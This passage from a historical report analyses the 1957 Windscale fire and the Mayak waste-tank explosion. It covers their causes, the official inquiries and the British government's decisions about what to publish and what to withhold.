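The remaining option was water, but hot metal can strip the oxygen out of water and leave hydrogen, which might have exploded when it mixed with the air in the pile. *Tom Tuohy, the man who saved Cumbria* (Lowry, 2017) quotes Tuohy's evidence to the inquiry that the staff were "quite honestly frightened of the water". The pumps had been in position since 3:45 a.m. At 7, managers decided to use them. They waited while the shift changed and people took cover, then turned on the hoses at 8:55. The men ran the water into two channels above the fire, first at 300 gallons a minute and then at 800, and for more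 than an hour it made little difference.

At 10:10 a.m. they switched off the shutdown fans, and the fire began to die at once. They kept the water running until 3:10 on Saturday afternoon, by which time the pile was cold.

The fans had been blowing air through the core for more than twenty hours. The operators had switched them on nearly three hours before anyone saw a fire, to cool what they thought was a pile with one burst cartridge, although some accounts say they turned the fans up to blow the flames out. After they found the fire, they still had reason to leave the fans running, because the airflow carried away some heat and probably kept smoke and hot gas away from the men working at the open front of the pile.

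Hampshire describes turning off the fans as the last resort that put out the fire, while Cross and colleagues credit both the water and the loss of air. The timing suggests that the loss of air was the main reason the flames stopped. But Tuohy's crew had been soaking the core for 75 minutes before the fans were turned off, and without the water the hot metal could easily have caught fire again when air returned.

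### What the committee concluded

Penney and his colleagues named the second heating as the primary cause of the accident, saying the operators had applied it too soon and too rapidly. Their account of the instruments largely explains why the second heating had looked safe. Engineers had placed the uranium thermocouples where the fuel ran hottest in normal operation. During an anneal, with the air cut off and the power low, the hottest point was some seven feet away in a core about 25 feet deep.

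The committee calculated that temperatures could have risen up to 40 percent more than the instruments recorded. The highest uranium reading during the second heating was 380 °C, and the committee thought the true temperature could have been about 450 °C. The size of the error depends on the temperature at which the rise began. If the uranium started at 205 °C, the recorded rise was 175 degrees, and a rise 40 percent larger, 245 degrees, gives 450 °C. If it started at 100 °C, the same percentage error gives 492 °C.

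Graphite at Windscale had reached 420 °C in an earlier anneal without a fire, so a reading of 380 °C would not have alarmed anybody there, though 450 °C might have. But the thermocouples had been in the wrong place in earlier anneals too, so some of the fuel had probably been hotter then than anyone knew, and had survived. The instrument error explains why Robertson did not see the danger, but not why this anneal ended in a fire when the earlier ones did not. The longer interval and the graphite left over from the eighth anneal are more likely explanations.

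The report gives the rate of temperature rise as 10 °C a minute in one place and 30 °C in another. A recorded rise of 175 degrees would take about 17 minutes at the lower rate, long enough for someone watching the dials to react, but less than six at the higher. This threefold discrepancy matters because "too rapidly" is half of the verdict against the second heating. Such a slip is unsurprising in a report that five busy men completed within ten days.

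The committee severely criticized Windscale's organization. The pile had no operating manual with instructions for a Wigner release, so Robertson had no written rule about when a second heating was allowed. Responsibility for technical decisions was unclear, and posts were unfilled. The committee also found that staff had raised the pile's temperatures over the years. Much later, Cross similarly listed among the accident's lessons that the Authority was "overstretched" and gave too little technical support to operations that had come to seem routine.

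Unfilled posts and missing instructions are to be expected at a plant whose managers put production first, but they are also common at plants with no deadline. Windscale was remote and had struggled to attract engineers since construction began. The committee did not attribute these weaknesses to the demand for plutonium and tritium, but given who its members were, this omission is poor evidence that the demand was harmless.

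The committee called the response to the fire "prompt and efficient" and praised the devotion of everyone involved. That is a fair description of how the men behaved, but more than sixteen hours passed between the first sight of glowing metal and the first water, and the fans ran for another 75 minutes after that. Much of the delay came from having no plan for a fire in the core, which was the organization's fault rather than theirs. The committee was more critical about the risk to the public, and thought it unsatisfactory that officials had to settle safe limits for several of the hazards "in haste after the accident had happened".

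In an interview that Reuters (1957) released in late November, a reporter asked Penney whether people or equipment had failed. Penney replied, "It was both," and spoke of an error of judgment during a standard operation. The operation was hardly standard, though, since it had no manual, went differently each time and regularly disabled the burst-cartridge scanner.

Penney's committee also recommended a more detailed technical assessment, and Macmillan appointed another committee to examine the design and operation of the piles and the controlled release of Wigner energy. An energy minister listed that committee's final report alongside the government's White Paper in a written answer in Hansard (1986).

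### Uranium or lithium-magnesium

The committee thought it most likely that a uranium cartridge failed first. A chain reaction produces most of its heat inside the uranium, so a burst of power heats the fuel before the graphite. On this account, the second heating damaged at least one aluminum can and let air reach the hot metal. The uranium then oxidized slowly, heating the cartridges around it, during the 53 hours between the start of the second heating and when the men opened the plug. This fits the charts, including the persistent heat at 20/53. But the committee could not rule out that one of the lithium-magnesium tritium cartridges had burned first.

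The case for the second possibility is good, and it rests on more than the flammable alloy and its single can. Cross and colleagues record that isotope cartridges, the staff's term for everything they irradiated other than fuel, had 977 narrow channels of their own. The thermocouples measured the temperature of the graphite and uranium, so an isotope cartridge could overheat without any instrument directly showing it.

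The ninth anneal may also have been the first in this pile to include many of the new tritium cartridges. A pile at full power needs 222 days to produce 40,000 megawatt-days, so the eighth anneal took place by the end of February 1957, or earlier if the pile ran below full power. The designers had introduced the thicker rod only in December 1956. If the eighth anneal came before the new cartridges went in, nobody had tested them during an anneal in Pile No. 1. This inference rests on the dates and the power rating, and a loading record could disprove it.

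Engineers who worked on the pile decades later did not settle the cause of the fire. In 2005 Cross and colleagues, who worked for the Authority, wrote that the precise cause was "still a source of conjecture". By 2013 Cross was offering a conjecture that differed from the committee's preferred account: poor instrumentation let the graphite overheat, the cans of isotope cartridges failed, and a runaway Wigner release followed, with uranium, isotope cartridges and graphite all oxidizing. Ervin's timetable says that damage to isotope cartridges was detected on Wednesday and damage to fuel on Thursday. That order would favor lithium-magnesium as the cause, but Ervin does not explain how anyone detected the first damage, and the chimney readings that made the operators suspect a burst cartridge came on Thursday.

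Inspecting the core might have revealed the cause of the fire. The fire and its heat affected about a fifth of the core, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Remote control*, and some 6,700 damaged fuel elements and 1,700 isotope cartridges are still inside. For decades engineers did not dare disturb them, because they feared that the firefighting water had left uranium hydride, which can ignite in air, and that moving it might restart the fire. Regulators accepted in 2006 that the risk was not credible, and between July and September 2007 a team passed an endoscope ten millimeters wide into 52 channels.

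Ervin reports that the fuel ranged from cartridges that looked new to lumps resembling clinker from a coal fire. The graphite varied just as much. Some blocks still had sharp edges, while others had lost so much material that openings several inches high joined neighboring channels. Earlier inspections had led to the conclusion that the graphite never caught fire, although the blue flames had suggested it did, and that burning fuel had damaged it only locally. The endoscope pictures complicate that conclusion slightly. Ervin's team attributed most of the loss to steam, which formed when the water hit hot metal and tore through the channels, and some possibly to collapsing bubbles. But they also suspected that the surface of some blocks had oxidized, much as charcoal does in a barbecue. Near many of the weathered surfaces lay solidified lead from the weights that kept cartridges from blowing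 out of the pile, and lead speeds up the oxidation of graphite.

So the graphite probably lost some material to oxidation but never sustained a fire of its own. That would rule out the most dramatic version of the accident, in which two thousand tons of graphite burned. It doesn't settle which metal burned first, because a channel full of clinker looks much the same whichever cartridge started the fire.

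How much of the accident can be attributed to the hurry for a hydrogen bomb depends partly on what ignited first. If it was a tritium cartridge, the deadline contributed fairly directly, through the cartridge redesign of December 1956. If it was uranium, the deadline contributed through the longer interval, the misplaced thermocouples and Robertson's decision, and the need for bombs was only one of several influences on those. The second heating matters in either case because it made everything in the core hotter. It would matter less if a pocket of graphite left over from the eighth anneal had been about to release its energy anyway, which the available evidence does not rule out.

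### Blaming the operators

Arnold accepted that the second heating contributed to the fire but objected to how the government used it. The government blamed the Windscale staff in its published account and withheld the Penney Report, which would have shown how little support the staff had. "It was so weasly," she told Barnaby. In her book she wrote that the staff had shown outstanding courage, yet people at the highest level had publicly held them partly responsible for the fire.

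The committee's own findings support her. Robertson had no manual, his thermocouples were in the wrong place, and the organization had not made clear who was responsible for technical decisions. He followed a practice that his colleagues had relaxed step by step over three years. Another physicist on that shift would quite likely have done the same, which is a good reason to look for the cause in these arrangements rather than in Robertson.

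Her argument does not make the verdict on the second heating wrong, though. Some thermocouple readings were not falling on the morning of 8 October, and he could have waited. An instruction to wait 24 hours and reheat only when every reading was falling would have formalized what the operators did in 1954 and 1955. Windscale would have lost less than a day of production in an interval of more than seven months.

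## Physical reconstruction of the Mayak explosion

Investigators at Mayak had much less evidence than Penney's committee, which could question the men who had run the anneal and could read their temperature charts. The explosion destroyed the tank, and the next day the radiation around the store measured between 360 and 1,000 roentgens an hour, according to plant archives cited in *Авария 1957 года* (Vasilenko, Aladova and colleagues, 2019). A brief dose of about 450 roentgens, an older unit of exposure, kills roughly half the people who receive it, so nobody could stay long enough to examine the wreckage. Crews later buried the spot under one to two meters of clean soil. Accounts of what happened inside the tank are therefore reconstructions from the chemistry of the waste, the heat it gave off, the damage nearby and the fallout.

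### The tank and its broken cooler

Tank 14 stood in the buried store where the operators had begun cooling the tanks only at intervals. The store was about two kilometers from the chemical plant, and its base was 8.2 meters underground. A concrete slab of about 160 tonnes covered the tank. Heat exchangers on the store's inner wall removed heat from the waste. According to Kabakchi, Putilov and Nazin (1995), in *Data Analysis and Physicochemical Modeling of the Radiation Accident*, the design made it impossible to repair a damaged exchanger.

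In 1956 the exchanger for tank 14 developed a fault, and the staff shut it off. Nobody tried to restore the cooling for more than a year, because plant specialists had wrongly calculated that the waste would stay stable without it. According to James Mahaffey's book *Atomic Accidents*, quoted at length in the essay *Soviet nuclear disasters*, a water pipe broke and the engineers, unwilling to dig up the tank, turned off the water and forgot about it. Both versions date the loss of cooling to 1956, but they differ on whether the staff miscalculated the risk or never calculated it. The first version, from Kabakchi and colleagues, is better supported because it draws on what Soviet specialists published in 1989, including a paper by Boris Nikipelov and others in the same journal.

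Mayak's waste store had problems before the 1957 explosion. Kuznetsov (2025), in *Засекреченная болезнь и борьба за жизнь*, a history based on the plant's archive, describes cooled waste tanks there as early as 1951, so the usual opening date of 1953 probably refers to a later group of tanks. In the early 1950s one of these tanks was damaged, and radioactive material escaped with the cooling water into the Techa. One response was to raise a dam downstream, which protected the river but did not improve the condition of the tanks.

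Kuznetsov also describes a January 1952 commission, led by the radiochemist I. E. Starik, that approved of keeping high-level waste in tanks but advised concentrating it so that it would take up far less room. Concentrated waste also produces more heat per cubic meter and has less water to boil away before the salts are dry. Kuznetsov doesn't record whether tank 14 received concentrated waste, but its contents were certainly highly radioactive. Korniushko (2023), in the slide set *Секретный завод «Маяк». Первая атомная катастрофа*, says the tank held about 256 cubic meters of liquid before it dried out. At 20 million curies, that comes to nearly 80 curies a liter.

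### Why the dry salts could explode

Mayak separated its plutonium by a method that Western plants never used. *The 1957 Kyshtym disaster* (Naseer, 2023) explains that workers dissolved the irradiated fuel in nitric acid, adjusted the chemical state of the plutonium, and then added acetic acid and a base. The uranium and plutonium came out as solid acetate salts. The liquid waste kept the nitrate from the nitric acid and the leftover acetate.

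Acetate, a salt of the acid in vinegar, contains carbon and hydrogen and can burn. Nitrate contains oxygen and releases some of it when hot, so a mixture of the two can burn in a closed tank without air. Gunpowder burns in the same way, with potassium nitrate supplying the oxygen. While the salts are dissolved, the water keeps them apart and stops the temperature from rising much above water's boiling point. Once the water has gone, only heat loss through the tank walls limits the temperature.

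The plant's central laboratory confirmed by experiment, after the accident, that poorly cooled waste could react in this way. Decades later, Kabakchi and colleagues measured the reaction on samples of about a tenth of a gram, heating each one while recording its weight and the heat it released. A mixture of 30 percent sodium acetate and 70 percent sodium nitrate first lost its water and then, at 385 °C, began to react intensely, releasing 620 kilojoules per kilogram. With only 10 percent acetate, the reaction began at 370 °C but was slow and released 83 kilojoules. For four units of nitrate to one of acetate, their reaction comes to:

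CH₃COONa + 4 NaNO₃ → 2 CO₂ + 1.5 H₂O + 0.5 Na₂O + 4 NaNO₂

Each nitrate gives up one oxygen atom and becomes nitrite, while the acetate turns into carbon dioxide and steam, which supply the pressure. For mixtures with at least four units of nitrate to each unit of acetate, Kabakchi and colleagues fitted the heat released to a straight line:

Q = 822.6 − 50.6x kilojoules per kilogram

Here x is the number of nitrate units per unit of acetate. The line reaches zero at about x = 16, beyond which extra nitrate only dilutes the fuel. A tank with little acetate could therefore have boiled dry and overheated without exploding. The danger depended on the composition of the waste as well as on the cooling, and according to Mahaffey, the plant filled its tanks with various solutions without distinguishing much between them.

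*The causes and consequences of the nuclear disaster* (Ondrejcsik and Vass, 2025) puts the temperature of the dry salts at 330 to 350 °C, somewhat below the temperature at which the laboratory samples reacted. Kabakchi and colleagues repeat the explanation that a spark from a faulty instrument set off the salts. They may be right, but the salts could have exploded without a spark. A laboratory sample of a tenth of a gram loses its heat to the surroundings almost at once, whereas tens of tonnes of salts hold it in, so a reaction too slow to notice in the laboratory could have heated the tank until the reaction ran away. The reported temperature is also unlikely to be reliable, given the state of the store's instruments.

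Sodium nitrate was the main oxidizer if the reported temperature of 350 °C is even roughly right. Naseer and Mahaffey both name ammonium nitrate, the fertilizer, instead. It is a more powerful explosive than sodium nitrate, but it begins to break down at around 200 °C, so little of it could have survived in salts that hot.

### How long the tank went without cooling

Kabakchi and colleagues write that the tank went uncooled for more than a year. Ondrejcsik and Vass place the failure in September 1957, when the tank's temperature control broke down and too little water reached it. We can test these accounts using the heat given off by the waste. The following estimate is original to this report.

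The tank held 740 petabecquerels of radioactivity, or 7.4 × 10¹⁷ decays a second. If each decay left one million electronvolts (1.6 × 10⁻¹³ joules) in the liquid, the waste produced about 120 kilowatts of heat. Boiling away a kilogram of water takes about 2.26 million joules, so 120 kilowatts would remove about 4.5 tonnes of water a day if no heat escaped.

An average of 1 MeV per decay is too high for this waste, because when fission products decay, part of the energy leaves with a neutrino, a particle that passes straight through the tank and the ground. Ondrejcsik and Vass attribute 65.8 percent of the activity to cerium-144, 24.8 percent to zirconium-95, 5.4 percent to strontium-90 and 3.7 percent to ruthenium-106, counting each substance with its decay product. With standard decay energies, the average is about 0.71 MeV. This reduces the heat to about 84 kilowatts, with 53 from cerium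 and 24 from zirconium, and the boil-off to 3.2 tonnes a day.

The amount of water is less certain. Many accounts put 70 to 80 tonnes of waste in the tank, but 300 cubic meters of liquid would weigh at least 300 tonnes. According to Korniushko's slides, the tank first held about 256 cubic meters of liquid, and 70 to 80 tonnes remained after it dried. This would plausibly explain the discrepancy, and the volume fits the size of the tank, but the slides are a weak source. With 250 tonnes of water as an upper limit, 84 kilowatts of heat would take about 12 days to warm the liquid to boiling, 78 days to boil it away and less than a week to heat the dry salts to 350 °C. That is about three months in total, or longer if much heat escaped.

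A cooling failure that began in September therefore could not have dried out a full tank, because four weeks of boiling would have removed only about 90 tonnes of water. A September failure can explain the explosion only if the tank had already lost most of its water, which means the cooling had been faulty for some time.

But a year without any cooling is too long. The waste gave off more heat earlier, because cerium-144 loses half its activity in 285 days and zirconium-95 in 64. *Chelyabinsk nuclear waste accident, 1957*, Johnston's entry in a database of radiation accidents, records that the plant kept adding waste to the tank until 10 April 1957. Allowing for decay, the same material would have been producing at least 240 kilowatts on that date. Between then and the explosion, it gave off enough heat to boil away about 950 tonnes of water, nearly four times what the tank could hold. Without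 cooling, a full tank would have boiled dry in about five weeks and probably exploded before June.

Soil and concrete conduct heat poorly. A buried tank of this size might lose 10 or 20 kilowatts through them, while the waste produced an average of about 144 kilowatts over those months. Something else must have been removing heat, most likely the water that the operators still ran at intervals to cool the other tanks. On this reading, tank 14 lost its own heat exchanger in 1956, and cooling from its surroundings kept it from drying out until the summer or early autumn of 1957, when that cooling was no longer enough. Both accounts would then be partly right. This conclusion assumes an activity of 740 petabecquerels, but even half that would have boiled a full, uncooled tank dry well before September.

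The ratio of zirconium-95 to cerium-144 also gives a rough date for the waste, because zirconium-95 decays much faster. It indicates that the fuel left the reactor about a year before the explosion, in the autumn of 1956. Workers had to let the fuel cool before they dissolved it, so most of the radioactivity must have entered the tank after the staff had shut off its heat exchanger.

This helps explain the specialists' mistake, but it also makes the management of the tank harder to defend. A calculation in 1956 that the waste would remain stable could have been correct for the tank's contents at the time. Every later batch added heat that the calculation had not included. Staff could have repeated it in about an hour if they knew how much radioactivity had gone in. *Soviet nuclear disasters* reproduces a passage in which American scientists who doubted in 1979 that a waste tank had exploded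 argued that the heat from fission products is precisely predictable. They were right about the physics, but the plant had to repeat the prediction each time it added waste.

### The force of the explosion

Estimates of the blast range from about 2 to 170 tonnes of TNT. Kabakchi and colleagues calculated the lowest, 2.4 to 4.1 tonnes, from the heat released by their laboratory samples and an assumed 30 tonnes of dry salts. They also calculated a pressure of up to 100 atmospheres inside the tank and a cloud about a kilometer high. They compare their result with Oleg Bukharin's estimate of 5 to 10 tonnes. Glass (1997), in *Russia*, a report for Radio Free Europe, gives 10 tonnes. According to Korniushko, the ministry's commission arrived at 25 to 29 tonnes in October 1957, and later studies of the damage on the site gave estimates from 8 to 170. Naseer gives 70 to 100 tonnes, and Mahaffey gives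 up to 100.

The higher yield estimates are hard to explain by the chemistry. If all 70 to 80 tonnes of salts had reacted at the highest rate of heat release that Kabakchi and colleagues measured, the explosion would have equaled about 10 tonnes of TNT. Their samples released less than half of the heat that the equation allows. A complete reaction would raise the yield to about 25 tonnes, close to the commission's figure. An ideal mixture, in which the nitrate gave up all its oxygen and left only nitrogen, could reach about 50 tonnes. A yield of 70 tonnes or more would require a stronger explosive, more salts or a contribution from a neighboring tank.

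Physical evidence from the site is mixed on the size of the explosion. The 160-tonne slab is weak evidence, because one tonne of TNT carries enough energy to raise it almost three kilometers if all of that energy went into lifting. The destruction of a brick wall 200 meters away is more useful, and is easier to explain with tens of tonnes than with four. The height of the cloud favors a smaller explosion. In the formula that Kabakchi and colleagues used, a height of one kilometer corresponds to a little over 2 tonnes, while 70 tonnes would have sent the cloud to about two kilometers. But the height grows only with the fifth root of the charge, so misjudging it by a fifth would change the estimated tonnage by a factor of two and a half.

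A blast of between a few tonnes and about 25 tonnes of TNT equivalent fits the evidence best. Even the smallest blast in that range would have produced enough pressure to burst the tank and throw its contents into the air. The damage can be explained without a nuclear explosion.

### Where the contents fell

Vasilenko and colleagues estimate that about 18 million of the tank's 20 million curies fell on the industrial site, leaving 2 million for the trace beyond it. The finer material took 10 or 11 hours to travel the 300 kilometers of the trace, an average of about 8 meters a second, which agrees with the recorded wind speed of 5 to 10. To deal with the nearby fallout, crews brought 93,500 cubic meters of clean soil to the area of the store, and by the end of March 1958 they had cut the dose rate there by a factor of 500.

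The usual total of 20 million curies counts everything that left the tank. ATOMICA, a Japanese nuclear encyclopedia, puts the total release at 2 million curies in its summary of the Soviet government's 1989 report to the IAEA, but that figure covers only the part that traveled beyond the site. Using the wrong figure to compare Kyshtym with another accident can therefore cause a tenfold error, even before accounting for which substances escaped. The larger figure is appropriate for the workers and soldiers on the site, and the smaller one for the villages.

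The figure for the trace probably rests on better evidence than the figure for the site. Surveyors could measure the trace's contamination over months and years, but the site's 18 million curies seems to have been calculated by subtracting the trace from what the tank was supposed to contain. If the plant's record of the contents was wrong, most of the error would fall on the site figure, and much of it would also carry into any calculation of the tank's heat.

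### The commission's verdict

The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, the bland name for the ministry in charge of Soviet nuclear weapons production, ran Mayak and also conducted the inquiry. Its commission reached its findings by 11 October, twelve days after the explosion. Efim Slavsky, the minister, then reported to the Central Committee of the Communist Party that the main culprits were the head of the radiochemical plant and its chief engineer, who had grossly violated the rules for operating the waste store. A ministry order he signed gave the physical cause as insufficient cooling, which let the waste heat up until it reacted. M. A. Demyanovich, the plant's director, took all the blame and lost his post.

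Two weeks after the explosion, without being able to inspect the tank, the ministry had the same basic explanation that chemists reached in the 1990s. The charge against the managers also has some merit, because they were responsible for a tank with no working exchanger, and the age of the waste suggests that the plant kept filling it for months.

But the managers had not designed the store, where nobody could repair the exchanger or reach the instruments. Once the exchanger had failed, they could obey a rule about cooling only by emptying the tank, which required space in another one. The Starik commission had recommended concentrated waste because it would take up less room, which suggests that space was already scarce in 1952. In his memo, Slavsky blames two men for breaking the rules but does not discuss whether the store allowed them to comply. Doing so could have extended the blame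 to the engineers who designed it, the officials who approved it and the ministry's own production targets.

Penney's inquiry had a similar conflict of interest, and it too found fault with a decision by staff at the site. But it also reported the misplaced thermocouples, the missing manual and the unfilled posts, so a reader of the full text could see why the second heating had looked safe. Slavsky's explanation gives no such detail about the plant specialists' calculation. That calculation is the best reason to think the managers believed the tank was safe. If they relied on it, the fault lay partly in how Mayak checked such work. Removing a director would not correct that or change the exchangers.

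Secrecy made these omissions easier. No engineer from outside the ministry could ask to see the calculation or find out how many other exchangers had failed. Kuznetsov writes that elsewhere at Mayak, secrecy rules kept flow meters and radiation monitors from being installed at the plant's waste discharge points until July 1951. He reports nothing similar about the tanks, so blaming secrecy for their failed instruments would go too far.

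Later accounts from Mayak differ in how much they blame people. *Experience in Eliminating the Consequences of the 1957 Accident*, a presentation by plant staff Batorshin and Mokrov (2013), attributes the explosion to technical failures and a violation of the cooling rules. Vasilenko and colleagues, several of whom also worked at the plant, mention only technical faults in the cooling system. Neither account names the design of the store as a cause.

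*Soviet nuclear disasters* lists the haste of Stalin's bomb program first among the causes but doesn't trace it to a decision about the tank. The best candidate for where haste may have mattered is the decision to keep adding waste after the exchanger failed. Under less pressure to produce plutonium, the plant could have processed less fuel that winter or waited until it had a sound tank for the waste. But nobody has published an order showing that production targets were the reason, and managers who trusted their specialists' calculation may have seen no need to wait.

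## What the British government published and withheld

Harold Macmillan had to answer to a Parliament that already knew about the Windscale fire, whereas Slavsky reported on the Mayak explosion to Communist Party leaders and to nobody outside the state. On 29 October 1957, the day the Penney Report reached him, Macmillan promised MPs "a full report to this House", according to Hansard (1957), the official record of parliamentary debates. On 8 November he instead presented a White Paper, the Atomic Energy Office's *Accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile on 10th October, 1957* (1957), which anyone could buy for one shilling and threepence.

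Macmillan told the Commons that Penney's committee had itself prepared the "less technical version" of its findings for the White Paper (Hansard, 1957). The government added a memorandum by Macmillan, another by the Authority on who was responsible, comments from an independent committee of the Medical Research Council, and an explanation of why power stations could not have the same accident. Sir Alexander Fleck, the chairman of the chemical company ICI, would lead three further committees on the technical and organizational lessons.

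### Who learned what, and when

The Cabinet's agenda for 6 November lists the Windscale accident between Egypt and wages policy (The National Archives, 1957). Lord Mills, the minister of power, gave the official version in a Lords debate on 21 November (Hansard, 1957). Batten used the files of the Authority and the Ministry of Agriculture to reconstruct how farmers heard about the contamination in *A Significant Moment in the Development of Nuclear Liability and Compensation*.

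| Date (1957) | Who was told | What they learned | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 October, early morning | Chief constable of Cumberland | There might be an emergency; he made plans for buses to move people out | Hansard |
| 12 October, night | Dairy farmers near the plant | They must not send out their milk | Batten |
| 14 October | Readers of *The Times* | The authorities had stopped milk from farms near Windscale | Batten |
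| 16 October | People at two local meetings | Davey could discuss the ban once the Authority had given permission | Batten |
| 24 October | Farmers at Gosforth | Davey answered questions about cattle, compensation and the ban | Batten |
| 28 October | The Authority | The full Penney Report | Hansard |
| 29 October | Macmillan, then the Commons | Macmillan received the report; MPs learned that he had it | Hansard |
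| 4 November | Regional agriculture officials | They should read out a text on legal liability and refuse to explain it | Batten |
| 6 November | The Cabinet | The accident was on the agenda | The National Archives |
| 8 November | Parliament and the public | The White Paper and Macmillan's statement | Hansard |

Nobody warned the public directly while the pile was burning. Frank Anderson, the local MP, complained that people did not hear of any danger for almost 24 hours. Macmillan replied on 12 November that the radioactivity measured "in the air or on the ground" had never come near a level that might put the public at risk (Hansard, 1957). His answer left out milk, which was the reason for the ban. Anderson also asked whether Windscale's managers had needed permission from headquarters to tell anyone, and Macmillan said he would need notice of that question. Batten's account suggests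 that the managers did need permission, at least for the public meetings.

The lack of information also made people afraid of things that were safe. Lord Rea, who lived near the plant, told the Lords that a pensioner had not dared to cut a cabbage in the garden for some days.

### What the public version kept, softened and left out

The government published the committee's main finding. Mills told the Lords that the second heating was the primary cause, and according to Nuclear Engineering International, the White Paper summarized the findings faithfully. But the government softened the account of responsibility. Macmillan's memorandum, which Lord Lawson quoted in the same debate (Hansard, 1957), adopted the Authority's explanation that the accident was due partly to inadequate instruments and partly to "faults of judgment by the operating staff", which were themselves due to "weaknesses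 of organisation".

The government blamed the organisation as well as the operators, although some retellings say it blamed only the operators. But ministers reduced the committee's severe criticism of unfilled posts, missing instructions and unclear responsibilities to the phrase "weaknesses of organisation". The criticism of the staff, by contrast, became more personal. The committee's conclusion concerned the timing and speed of the heating, while the men's employer attributed "faults of judgment" to them. Macmillan also told MPs twice that the fire had started during a "routine maintenance operation", which made the fault look like a slip in a familiar job.

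The government was fairly open about the instruments. Viscount Stonehaven had learned enough from the White Paper to discuss whether the thermocouples were in the right places. He also thought that its paragraph on the burst-cartridge scanner could mean that the scanner had jammed in previous Wigner releases. Mills told him that engineers had checked it just before this release and that only the accident had made it jam. The scanner had in fact jammed in earlier releases, so Mills's answer steered Stonehaven away from a correct reading.

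Ministers left the military cartridges out of their explanations, although Penney's committee could not rule out that a lithium-magnesium cartridge, used to make tritium, had started the fire. Mills told the Lords that the piles made plutonium for the military program, and that one or more "cartridges" had failed and their contents had oxidized. He did not mention lithium or tritium. Several MPs suspected a secret experiment, and both he and Macmillan denied that any experiment, civil or military, had caused the fire. The denial was accurate, because making tritium was production, but it did not address the broader concern about secret military work. Nuclear Engineering International repeats the confusion. It reports that Penney found no evidence of undisclosed weapons materials, but the same article quotes his committee on the lithium-magnesium cartridges.

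The omission of polonium was more serious. Windscale made polonium-210 by irradiating bismuth, and bomb designers combined it with beryllium to supply the neutrons that start a nuclear explosion. Some of it escaped in the fire. According to a review essay in The New York Review of Books, nobody told the Medical Research Council's committee. The committee concluded that it was "in the highest degree unlikely" that anyone had come to harm, which was the most reassuring statement in the White Paper. Readers would have taken this for an independent check, but the scientists who wrote it did not have a full account of the radioactive material released.

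The release of polonium in the Windscale fire was in print by 1958. A written answer in Hansard (1988) lists two publications from that year in which the Authority's own staff referred to it, one in *Nature* and the other in the proceedings of a United Nations conference. Official estimates of the fire's effects still left it out until 1983. The Christian Science Monitor's *Recklessness and deceit in Britain's nuclear industry* therefore overstates the secrecy when it describes the polonium as a 26-year secret that came out in 1983. It also overstates the reason for secrecy when it explains that mentioning polonium would have revealed how Britain made its hydrogen bomb. Polonium belonged to the trigger of a fission bomb, the American bombs of 1945 had already used it, and a foreign weapons designer could have read either of the 1958 publications.

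### Macmillan's reasons

Publicly, Macmillan wrote in the White Paper that publishing the Penney Report would not be in the national interest, because it was a technical document about a "defence installation" and the committee had written it to help the Authority manage Windscale. His office does seem to have treated the accident as a weapons matter. The catalogue of The National Archives (1957) lists the report in a prime minister's file headed "Tube Alloys", the wartime code name for work on the bomb.

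Macmillan's private reason was that he wanted to restore nuclear cooperation with the United States. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on American diplomatic records shows that he wrote to President Eisenhower and John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, on 10 October, the day the operators found the fire. Later that month he went to Washington, where Eisenhower agreed to ask Congress to relax the 1946 law that had ended the cooperation. Macmillan returned to a report that he described as "prepared with scrupulous honesty, even ruthlessness", as quoted by Nuclear Engineering International. Daxue Sun, an engineer at Sellafield, quotes him as writing that publication might "put in jeopardy" Britain's hope of persuading Congress to accept Eisenhower's proposal.

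Sun is a careless source who at one point mistakenly describes Penney answering questions at the inquiry he led, and the quotation is garbled in places. But the quotation fits the timing and what Davies was told by Richard Wakeford, the editor of the journal that reprinted the report. Wakeford's explanation was that Macmillan thought the failings identified in the report could lose Britain the agreement.

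Macmillan also worried about confidence in nuclear power at home. Learning on Screen's *Windscale accident papers released* (1988) summarizes a radio broadcast of 1 January 1988 about the newly opened files, which showed that he had ordered a rewrite after warnings that Penney's report would damage public confidence in the industry. Macmillan had said that Penney's committee prepared the published version. These accounts can both be true if he asked the committee to do the rewrite. He had hinted at his concern in the Commons on 29 October, when he spoke of protecting the "tremendous, unique reputation of our scientists". The opposition shared this concern. Alfred Robens, a Labour MP, pressed him to make clear that power stations could not have such an accident, because Britain hoped to export them.

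Decades later, Macmillan's grandson, Lord Stockton, gave a harsher account, suggesting that Macmillan feared Congress would block the collaboration if it learned that reckless decisions by the British government had led to the fire. The words recorded at the time express the fear of Congress but do not show that Macmillan held his own government responsible. His grandson's later impression is weak evidence that he did.

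The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958, and it took effect on 4 August. It let them exchange nuclear technology, materials and information, and Macmillan called it "the Great Prize". It is hard to tell whether withholding the report helped secure it. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on 4 October 1957, which gave Americans a new reason to want capable allies. On 8 November, the day the White Paper came out, Britain exploded a hydrogen bomb in the megaton range. These two events probably mattered more to Congress than how Britain had managed one old reactor. But Macmillan had to decide whether to publish the report before he knew how Congress would react, and he had an obvious reason to keep Congress from seeing an embarrassing one.

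### The operators

Mills assured the Lords that there was "no question of finding fault with any individual". The newspapers looked for culprits anyway, and at least one man they named had been absent throughout the crisis. By early December the staff's union, the Institution of Professional Civil Servants, was asking Macmillan to prevent a complete breakdown of staff relations at Windscale. *Accident at Windscale* (1957), in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, reports the union's complaints that the scientist blamed for the decision that wrecked the pile had not been there when it was made, and that the government had misled the public because nobody had yet found the main cause.

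The second complaint has held up well, since engineers still disagree about which cartridge burned first. The first is harder to assess. If the union meant Ian Robertson, its complaint conflicts with the usual account, in which he decided on the second heating. But Sun quotes an exchange, apparently from the inquiry, in which a witness could not quite remember whether he had ordered it. If the exchange is genuine, the committee may have had trouble establishing who made the decision, and ministers had good reason to be more careful about the staff's judgment.

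The operators also had very little to guide them. David Mosey, who spent thirty years in the Canadian nuclear industry and wrote a book on reactor accidents, found that the only formal written guidance for the anneal was a memo of fewer than a hundred words. Ronald Gausden, who was in charge of the piles on the day of the fire, was deeply affected by the experience. He later joined the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, the regulator the government created after the accident, and became its head in 1976. Someone in government evidently did not hold the fire against him, but he and his colleagues could not point to the full report in their own defense until 1988.

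### The strontium release earlier in 1957

The government published far less about another release that year. In January 1989 Lord Hatch of Lusby, a Labour peer, asked about an accident at Windscale before the fire. Baroness Hooper, answering for the government, confirmed "an unplanned release of Strontium 90 earlier in 1957" (Hansard, 1989). Hatch said that it had contaminated more than 800 farms, and that people kept drinking milk from those farms while medical advisers were lowering the permitted level of strontium-90. Hooper did not confirm those details. She said that the papers opened that month were not the first report of the incident, and that later inquiries into health around the site had received the information.

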